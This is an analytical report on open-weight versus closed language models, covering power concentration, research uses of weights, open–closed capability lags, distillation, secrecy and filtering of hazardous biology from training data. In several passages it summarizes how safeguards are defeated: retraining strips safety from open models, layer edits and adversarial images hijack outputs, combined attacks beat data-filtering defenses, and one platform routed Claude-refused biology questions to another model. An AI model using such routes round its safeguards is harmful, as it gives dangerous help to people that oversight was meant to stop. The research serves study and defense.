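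Companies and governments already have some of this control. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Anthropic launched the model with filters for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI development, and that the government took it offline after three days. It later returned. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how quickly Fable balked at biology questions, but adds that it now handles them somewhat more gracefully. Nobody could have taken an open-weight model away from people who had already downloaded it.

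A refusal of this kind withholds an explanation, which makes research harder to absorb but not harder to access. It matters most to people who have no expert to ask. For now, readers can still go to journals, libraries and free preprints. The argument about power is partly a prediction that people will come to depend on LLMs much more than they do today.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company that controls access to the best models can start to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. He thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful and serious, but that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* raises a similar concern about governments, which could more easily interfere with people's access to information if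 there were only a few closed models.

Surveillance can limit what people learn even when a model would answer them. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, writes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy) that dissidents cannot safely use ChatGPT or Claude, because governments can demand the companies' records and spies can steal them. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments. A model that runs on the user's own computer avoids both problems.

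Gladstein is mostly concerned with how activists plan protests and run campaigns, but the point also applies to research. Someone who wants to understand a banned subject may not ask about it if the question leaves a record. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough for the assistants activists need, so many of the people he has in mind cannot yet benefit fully.

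Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, doubts that open models do much to change who holds power. In *Reframing Impact*, Whittaker (2026) argues that even open-source AI needs huge amounts of data, labor and infrastructure, so the companies that have them keep their advantage. *If open source is to win, it must go public* proposes public infrastructure to run open models, because large models, unlike ordinary software, need expensive computing and continued oversight that few organizations can provide.

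This objection is convincing about the AI market but less so about knowledge. A university or a small company can run a model that it could not have trained. If one host refuses to answer a question, another can answer it with the same weights, so control over what people can ask may weaken even while the market stays concentrated. ACLU of Oklahoma adds that open research spreads the expertise needed to build models, which should increase the number of models and reduce the power of each.

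An open model's developer chooses what the model learns, but users can retrain it. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. A user could probably remove political censorship in the same way. People who value open weights as a check on power and people who fear their misuse are therefore often talking about the same property, users' ability to retrain the model. Amodei mentions promising research on making open models safer, but a government that wanted permanent censorship could also use a safeguard that users cannot remove.

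### What researchers need weights for

Most scientists who use an LLM to explain a paper or write code don't need its weights, but researchers who study or adapt the models themselves often do. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed more than 500 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models. They identified 258 uses of these models in 242 distinct papers that required the weights.

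One study sorted what researchers do with models into eight categories. Five require access to the model's weights, and two more mostly require it. The eighth is prompting, or sending a model inputs and studying its outputs, which anyone can do with a closed model. In a comparison sample of 135 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompting.

The most common use of the weights was fine-tuning, or further training for a particular subject or task, which 67 percent of the open-model papers did. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Fine-tuning is a direct way for open models to spread research knowledge, because a group with specialist data can build a tool for its field without paying to train a model from scratch.

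Researchers examined a model's internal workings in 27 percent of the papers. Some of this work makes models safer. One group changed individual layers of a model and found that even small edits could lead to unethical answers about subjects such as biotechnology. Another designed images that made a model produce whatever output an attacker chose more than 80 percent of the time, exposing a weakness that developers need to fix.

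Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models, and most of their sample comes from computer science and AI. Their percentages therefore show the variety of ways researchers use weights, but not how much of science depends on those weights.

GPT-2 accounts for 49 of the 258 uses in their sample, though OpenAI at first withheld its full weights as too dangerous. Withholding them permanently would have prevented some useful research. But GPT-2's long usefulness also suggests that researchers can learn a lot from models far behind the best ones. Most of the models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics chip or a few. A rule that covered only the most capable models would still allow much of this work, although findings about small models may not hold for large ones.

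### Why closed models weaken scientific conclusions

A closed model can make researchers' conclusions unreliable even when they only want to prompt it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons.

The "versioning problem" is that a closed model can change or disappear. In one study, performance on a test of recognizing prime numbers varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in that study are now gone, so nobody can repeat the work on them. Eventually, nobody will be able to repeat any uplift trial that uses a closed model either.

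The "credit assignment problem" is that a researcher cannot tell which part of a closed product produced an answer, because the product has other parts besides the language model, which may include web search, hidden instructions and filters. Fable 5 was an extreme case. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that Fable 5 refused some of the outside testers' prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that the testers could not readily tell which model was responding.

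Closed models usually provide only text, a limitation called the "information restriction problem." An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, and most methods for judging its confidence in an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, rely on those probabilities. A researcher can ask a chatbot how confident it is, but its reply may not match the probabilities.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, as Michaelov and colleagues show for six kinds of research.

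| Goal of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explain behavior from a model's outputs | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Yes |
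| Explain behavior from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, since data or training code may also be necessary |

OpenAI's mathematical results belong in the second row, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that produced it. Scientific reliability is therefore not a reason to demand the model's weights for this kind of work.

Developers could solve some of the other problems without publishing weights. They could keep old versions available, let researchers switch off the surrounding software and provide more information about each answer. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees fixed, lasting versions. Miller and colleagues explain that deeper access is also rare because it can expose trade secrets and because companies worry about revenue and competition. If governments or funders required better access for researchers,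 the scientific case for releasing the most capable models would weaken. Until then, researchers who need to look inside a model will mostly have to use open ones.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Some writers accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and focus on preparing for this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A persuasive email can be used to sell something or to commit fraud, and the model that writes it lacks the context to distinguish the two. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely more on defenses outside the model, such as filters in email programs. They also think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society less resilient, because one failure could affect everyone.

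Resilience works best against frequent, limited harms such as fraud, because defenders learn from each incident and society survives it. It is harder to rely on against a pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions. But Esvelt's respirators and germ-killing lights are also a form of resilience, and they can be put in place before a disaster.

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) for the time between the first appearance of a worrying AI capability and its wide availability. She wants governments and companies to use that time to strengthen defenses. She argues that trying to stop a capability's spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of reaching it falls quickly.

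Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is close to what Toner recommends. The company announced the model about five months before its September study of GLM-5.3, and at first gave only selected defenders access. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a model of similar ability. That number probably overstates the protection, since someone still has to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix.

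A developer of open models can also create a buffer by giving security partners access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By late September, anyone could download it. Buffers may be getting shorter. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten. Four to seven months may be long enough to patch a program, but it is far too short to develop and distribute most vaccines.

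Alexander is neutral about open weights, partly for political reasons. He expects dangerous open models to cause expensive hacking before anything worse, and he thinks governments will then restrict them. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would fail and use up the goodwill of people worried about AI. He also takes the case for open weights seriously, because they are the only way for people to own the AI they use.

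For biology, his argument depends on a small attack alarming governments before a huge one becomes possible. He reasons that this should happen because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly. But he admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack first.

Whether governments get a warning depends on how often people attempt attacks, as some invented numbers illustrate. Going from twice as deadly to 1,000 times as deadly takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. If someone attempts an attack once a decade on average, there is a 74 percent chance that nobody will try in those three years and governments will get no warning. If AI raises the rate to one attempt a year, that chance falls to 5 percent. Alexander expects attacks to become more frequent as they become deadlier,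 and thinks that hacking alone would be enough warning.

A ban after the first attack could stop the release of stronger models, but it would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. Waiting for an attack before imposing a ban is therefore safe only if the models released by then can do limited damage.

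## How AI research itself spreads between laboratories

How much damage released models can do by a given date depends on how quickly open developers match the best closed models, which depends in turn on how discoveries about building AI spread between laboratories. AI research is also a good place to look for an effect of LLMs on how research knowledge spreads. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, where LLMs have helped people most, and outsiders can measure when one company's model matches another's.

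### Openness, progress and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He treated it as a matter of degree, pointing out that even the most open laboratories did not put webcams in their meetings.

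He thought the short-run case for openness was fairly simple. Any number of people can use the same code or algorithm, so sharing it spreads the best current techniques at little cost. He expected the effect to be small, because so much was already public.

Incentives also matter over periods long enough for new research, because a company that can't keep an idea to itself may earn too little from it to pay for the next one. But Bostrom listed several reasons why companies would still invest in research. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. He also cited Cohen and Levinthal's point that doing research helps a firm use research done by others.

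Bostrom therefore distinguished one developer choosing to share more from a rule requiring every developer to do so. A single developer's choice leaves most of its rivals' incentives in place and plausibly speeds up progress, especially in theoretical work. A general rule could speed progress up or slow it down. He thought faster progress would probably be good over this period, mainly because of its economic benefits.

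Bostrom's main worry about the long run was racing. He thought that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could leave the leading developer less time for safety testing around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a dangerous new system and still be first. If shared code and ideas cut its lead to two months, it would fall behind by running the same tests, so it might skip them. Openness could also make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI. Bostrom was more confident about openness on safety methods and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

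He noted that the conclusion may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today benefit from faster progress, since some of them would otherwise die before the benefits arrive. For all future generations, a few years' delay would do little harm compared with a catastrophe.

Competition can also intensify without much openness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025, while leading releases in the two earlier periods they studied came 120 and 213 days apart. They also report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. For Claude Fable 5, they estimate a wait of about 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Bostrom's argument would predict a shorter wait, but two models are too few to establish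 a trend, and companies use that time for more than safety testing.

### How long GPT-3 took to copy

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had a better model seven months later, but that nobody deliberately copied GPT-3 and shared the result until Meta did so after 23 months. Meta's model, OPT-175B, was as good as GPT-3, and approved researchers could download it.

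DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computer chips it needed to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, it and Google's own AI laboratories had not realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improved as they were made larger. This insight was an idea hazard of the kind Bostrom described in 2011, because a capable rival needed little else to build a similar model.

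Most other groups knew about GPT-3 but could not replicate it. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to enough computing power, followed by expertise. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing power for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy two years later. Part of the difference came from newer chips and from software and technical advice that other developers had published in the meantime.

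Money could partly replace skill. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With about $10 million, a group could have made more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years' experience of large models between them. Like the British laser builders, the group would still have needed someone who had done something similar before.

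Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up copying, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. He also described a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of methods each make the full model easier to build. A developer can therefore help its rivals a great deal without releasing the model's weights, as OpenAI had already done with GPT-2.

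He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries in about six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. A range that wide seems reasonable, given that he studied only nine models and many of his figures are best guesses.

### How far open models trail closed ones now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models using an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) estimates a four-month lag for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

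For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the other model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag is six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the other model's.

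Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why Epoch's rule matters. When it came out on April 20, 2026, it scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 18, 2025). By these best estimates, closed models had passed its level at least five months before its release. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 148 to 159, so Epoch's rule can match it with much newer models.

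The average gap between the best open and closed models was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag therefore looks longer than four months when measured by OpenAI's own progress.

The estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks comes from a different method. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The four and seven months are therefore results from two kinds of test, not a margin of error. UK AISI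 gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

Estimates of how far a model lags behind the best can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. By DeepSeek's own figures, its open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models when it came out in April. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it was five months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used tests in five fields and put the lag at about eight months. Some of CAISI's tests are unpublished, so developers cannot train their models on those questions.

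CAISI borrowed its method from the scoring of school exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a point scale on which every additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

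| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best overall model each day, counting near-ties as catching up | 4 months |
| The same, not counting near-ties | As above | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |

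These figures don't show whether the gap between open and closed models is larger or smaller in hacking than in general, because Epoch averages over five months of releases, the two government bodies test particular models, and the benchmarks differ. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that private tests may overstate it if they run open models through hosts that degrade their performance. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in coding, because so much code is public and a computer can check whether a program works.

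An estimate can also go out of date quickly. AISI cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, the next strong open model, did not repeat them. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

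All these estimates measure how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that estimating how long open models will take to reach today's best closed model is a separate problem that requires a forecast. Defenders need that forecast to know how long they have to prepare. If the measured lag is four months but closed models have just made an unusually large jump, defenders could have much longer than four months.

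Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of LLMs into three eras and claim that in each era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era, in 4.8 months. But the trend consists of three points, and the last depends on which model starts the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues also say that Kimi K3 can beat Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

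### How discoveries travel

Open developers have kept up despite having far less computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. He considers several ways such companies could compensate for having less compute.

Research spreads between laboratories through published papers and staff moves, but neither obviously favors the laboratories that are behind. Leading laboratories read the papers too, so a discovery at DeepSeek can end up in a model from OpenAI. Researchers who change employers bring experience that papers don't convey, and they move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, in France, but the richest laboratories pay the most. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year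 at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Releasing a model's weights lets other people use it without learning how to make one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that running an open model of GPT-3's size for a day, producing 150 million words, would cost about $240 in computing. Even the largest use he thought feasible would cost only about a fifth as much in compute as developing the model. Recipients can also build on the model, though they may absorb little of the research behind it.

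Distillation is the channel that most helps laboratories that are behind. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Ho reports that about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho thinks MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

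Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a mathematics test, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9 percent on MATH, but only 33.8 percent on GPQA. Ho's rough guess is that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. He adds that a model also needs a lot of its own trial and error to become good at reasoning.

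The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. Closed models may refuse most requests for working attacks, so their answers would contain little of that skill for another model to copy. If so, the filters that frustrated Hugging Face's staff also slow the spread of hacking ability to open models. But Kimi K3's developer may have put less effort into the model's hacking ability, and the test results are consistent with both explanations.

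### Agents that rebuild published methods

LLMs could become another way for AI research to spread. A good coding agent, an LLM that writes and runs programs by itself, might turn a published method into working software with little human help. That would remove much of the work of applying another laboratory's paper.

OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, was an early test of whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent earned about 21 percent of the available marks across 20 papers. That score is weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

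In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the harder task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers, chosen so that the agents could not have seen the answers. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

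Two papers are a small sample, but if agents are good at engineering and poor at research, they should help followers more than leaders, provided that both have equally good agents. A laboratory that is trying to catch up already knows which ideas worked elsewhere and mostly has to make them work again, while a leader has to find new ideas.

Ho points out that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. He thinks the gains from this are not yet decisive but may become so within a few years, and other laboratories would then fall further behind.

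Labor is also a small part of the cost of a large model. Cottier estimated that compute for an average GPT-3-like project cost 16 times as much as salaries. If AI agents had done all the work for free, the project would have cost only about 6 percent less. His range for the ratio is 3 to 81, so the saving could have been up to 25 percent. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of finding experienced people, and agents might help more with that than with salary costs.

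Agents make a bigger difference when the task needs little compute. Epoch reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

None of these studies isolates the effect of LLMs on the open-weight lag. GPT-3's copy took 23 months and today's lag is four to eight months, but over the same years chips improved, more companies entered the race and distillation became possible, so the difference doesn't show how much LLMs contributed. LLMs can also shorten the lag in months without helping followers catch up. If a laboratory is six months of work behind and everyone starts working twice as fast, the lag falls to three months, although the laboratory is still the same amount of work behind.

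A better test would give several teams the same newly published method and let only some of them use agents. If the teams with agents finished sooner, that would show that agents help teams apply published methods faster. To learn whether the lag behind the leaders had changed, researchers would also need to know how much agents had sped up the leaders.

### Whether leading laboratories publish less

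When Bostrom wrote in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Cottier found that by 2020 and 2021 developers had begun to wait before publishing. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for an estimated four months and DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, its rival to GPT-3, for nine, partly to delay wide access to such models. He gave a 70 percent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about language models. In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method.

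The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns individual models more than papers. The table behind Epoch's May estimate lists the training compute for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only a weak sign of secrecy, because the table also lacks a figure for Kimi K2.6, which is open. OpenAI's mathematical results are clearer evidence of secrecy, since the company withheld the prompts and the model's name.

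Some companies have moved from releasing their models' weights to withholding them, and others have done the reverse. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open-source AI was "the path forward", but Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, though it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Ho sees signs that Alibaba is also moving toward closed releases. Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek's success. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, which scored about nine points higher on Epoch's index.

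The leading companies disclose less about how they build their best models than they did in 2020. This evidence doesn't show whether they publish fewer papers overall. A count of papers could mislead, because a company can publish hundreds while holding back the two or three that its rivals most want to read.

### Whether secrecy slows rivals

In the best-known cases, rivals copied models faster when developers disclosed less about them, which suggests that secrecy was not the main thing holding rivals back. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, but the first open copy took almost two years. It revealed much less about how it trained o1, yet several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months, and open models fully matched o1-preview in 8.5 months. Ho notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins,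 within seven months despite limited public information.

Secrecy may still have an effect. Rivals had far more money and better chips by the time of o1, and might have copied it even faster from a full description. Cottier thinks that delaying the GPT-3 and Gopher papers probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

Delaying publication, however, can slow rivals by at most the length of the delay or the time they would need to make the discovery themselves, whichever is shorter. If his six-month estimate is right, a nine-month delay slows them by at most six months. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because rivals also learn from departing employees and from the product itself.

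Releasing a new kind of model may reveal the most valuable part of the secret, which is that it works and is worth the cost of imitating. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. Competitors can also train their own models on the released model's answers, even if its developer has published little or nothing about it.

A company could avoid much of this by keeping its best models to itself or a few customers, but it would lose revenue. It would also have to keep quiet about their results. In October, competitors could not train on the answers of OpenAI's mathematical model, but they learned that a model could complete Balaban's program.

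## What can be restricted: papers, training data, answers or weights

Restrictions on the spread of knowledge can apply to papers, training data, answers or weights. OpenAI published its model's proofs but did not release the model. Another developer might release a model but exclude a dangerous subject from its training data. A restriction at one of these points often fails because another remains open.

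| Place | What a restriction blocks | Who loses by it | How long it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Access to the finding, for people and models alike | Everyone who would have used the finding well | Until someone leaks or rediscovers it |
| Training data | A model's own knowledge of a subject | People with legitimate questions about the subject | Until someone supplies the missing text |
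| Answers | A closed model's explanations and practical help | Legitimate users whom the developer turns away | Until the user gets past the filters or finds another model |
| Weights | Private, unmonitored use of a model | Researchers, defenders and people who cannot use a closed service | Until another developer releases an equally capable model |

### Papers

Withholding a paper is the most thorough of these restrictions, because models can't learn an unpublished detail in training and users can't paste it into a chatbot. It also has the biggest downside, because it keeps the detail from every reader, including those who would have used it to design a vaccine.

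In the United States, the main rules apply before anyone writes a paper. Under a 2024 federal policy, scientists who receive government money for work on certain pathogens and toxins must work with their institutions to assess whether others could misuse the results. If so, they need a plan to reduce the risk, which can cover how they publish. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for some research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Rules tied to funding can stop an experiment before it produces findings to withhold, but they have little effect on laboratories that do not take government money or that work in other countries.

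Journals rely mostly on their editors to restrict papers. In 2003, editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they should change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. But an editor sees a paper only after the experiment, when several people already know the result, and authors can often post a preprint before any editor has read the paper.

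Journals also can't take back what they have printed. In 2011 the NSABB wanted the H5N1 papers to leave out the mutations that let the virus spread between ferrets, but the journals eventually printed those details. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) lists sample questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of what AI models know about hazardous biology. One asks which mutations appeared when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammal. The test's designers chose questions they considered harmless in themselves, but research on this subject is now ordinary training material for LLMs.

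### Training data

A developer can leave those papers out of a model's training data, even though it can't unpublish them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the available text and others on filtered text.

The filter began with a list of terms that an LLM had drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they were kept. For the strictest models, the researchers removed every flagged document. For others, in the last phase of training, a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored the nearly half that it judged harmless. The second program used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

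A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the material. Each question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

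The bigger advantage of filtering was that it made the missing knowledge harder to restore. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has already learned the dangerous material, and a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo them. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Even harmless retraining on encyclopedia articles weakened the safeguards that the researchers had added afterward, but it did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models. This is useful because most people who adapt an open model don't intend to make it dangerous and may not notice if they do.

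Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power would not stop a determined group for long. O'Brien and colleagues think good text would be harder to get. WMDP-Bio reports that its data and questions cost more than $200,000, even though the material was fairly harmless.

A more basic limit of filtering is that the filtered models still made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers showed them one. Such a model can't recall the relevant paper, but it can explain one that the user has found. Filtering therefore removes most of a model's help with access but leaves its help with absorption. An additional safeguard blocked many answers drawn from supplied passages, though none of the defenses withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the text gains less from the model anyway. That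 is true of access, but a beginner who has found a virology paper may still need it explained.

A model might also infer facts that its training data left out. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained an LLM on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then say that the city was Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. The filtered biology models evidently did not reconstruct much, since they scored near chance, but they were small, and a model a hundred times larger might do better.

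Filtering most hurts biologists with legitimate questions, because vaccine research uses the same documents. A closed developer could limit this loss by keeping the removed text in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Archives of biological data could similarly leave nearly everything open and check who requests the few datasets from which a model would learn something dangerous. Neither arrangement would help users of an open-weight model, because nobody can check them.

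O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text out of caution.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic text. Their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because each is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents won't learn it. Rudeness, or a tendency to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any text.

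Hacking skills are similarly hard to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. A developer who removed everything relevant to writing programs that attack other software would also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers. Models also get better at hacking through practice. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to later training. Axios reports that the company used controlled environments where the model practiced finding flaws. Filtering the original text could not have removed skills that the model acquired afterward.

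Models can learn hacking well through practice because a computer can check within seconds whether an attempt succeeded. In biology, somebody has to run an experiment to find out. This makes it harder for a model to use trial and error to regain knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, at least until laboratories let AI systems run large numbers of experiments on their own.

### Answers

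A closed model's developer can also decide question by question what to answer. It can train the model to refuse, run separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, keep records, close accounts, and give trusted users more access than others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how this works in biology. Anthropic knows of no other company that has published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons.

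Anthropic's account from September 2026 describes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. The users had hidden their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer its service there. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, their countries and most of the technical details, and it does not claim that they meant harm.

One case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and evading immunity. The request led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days.

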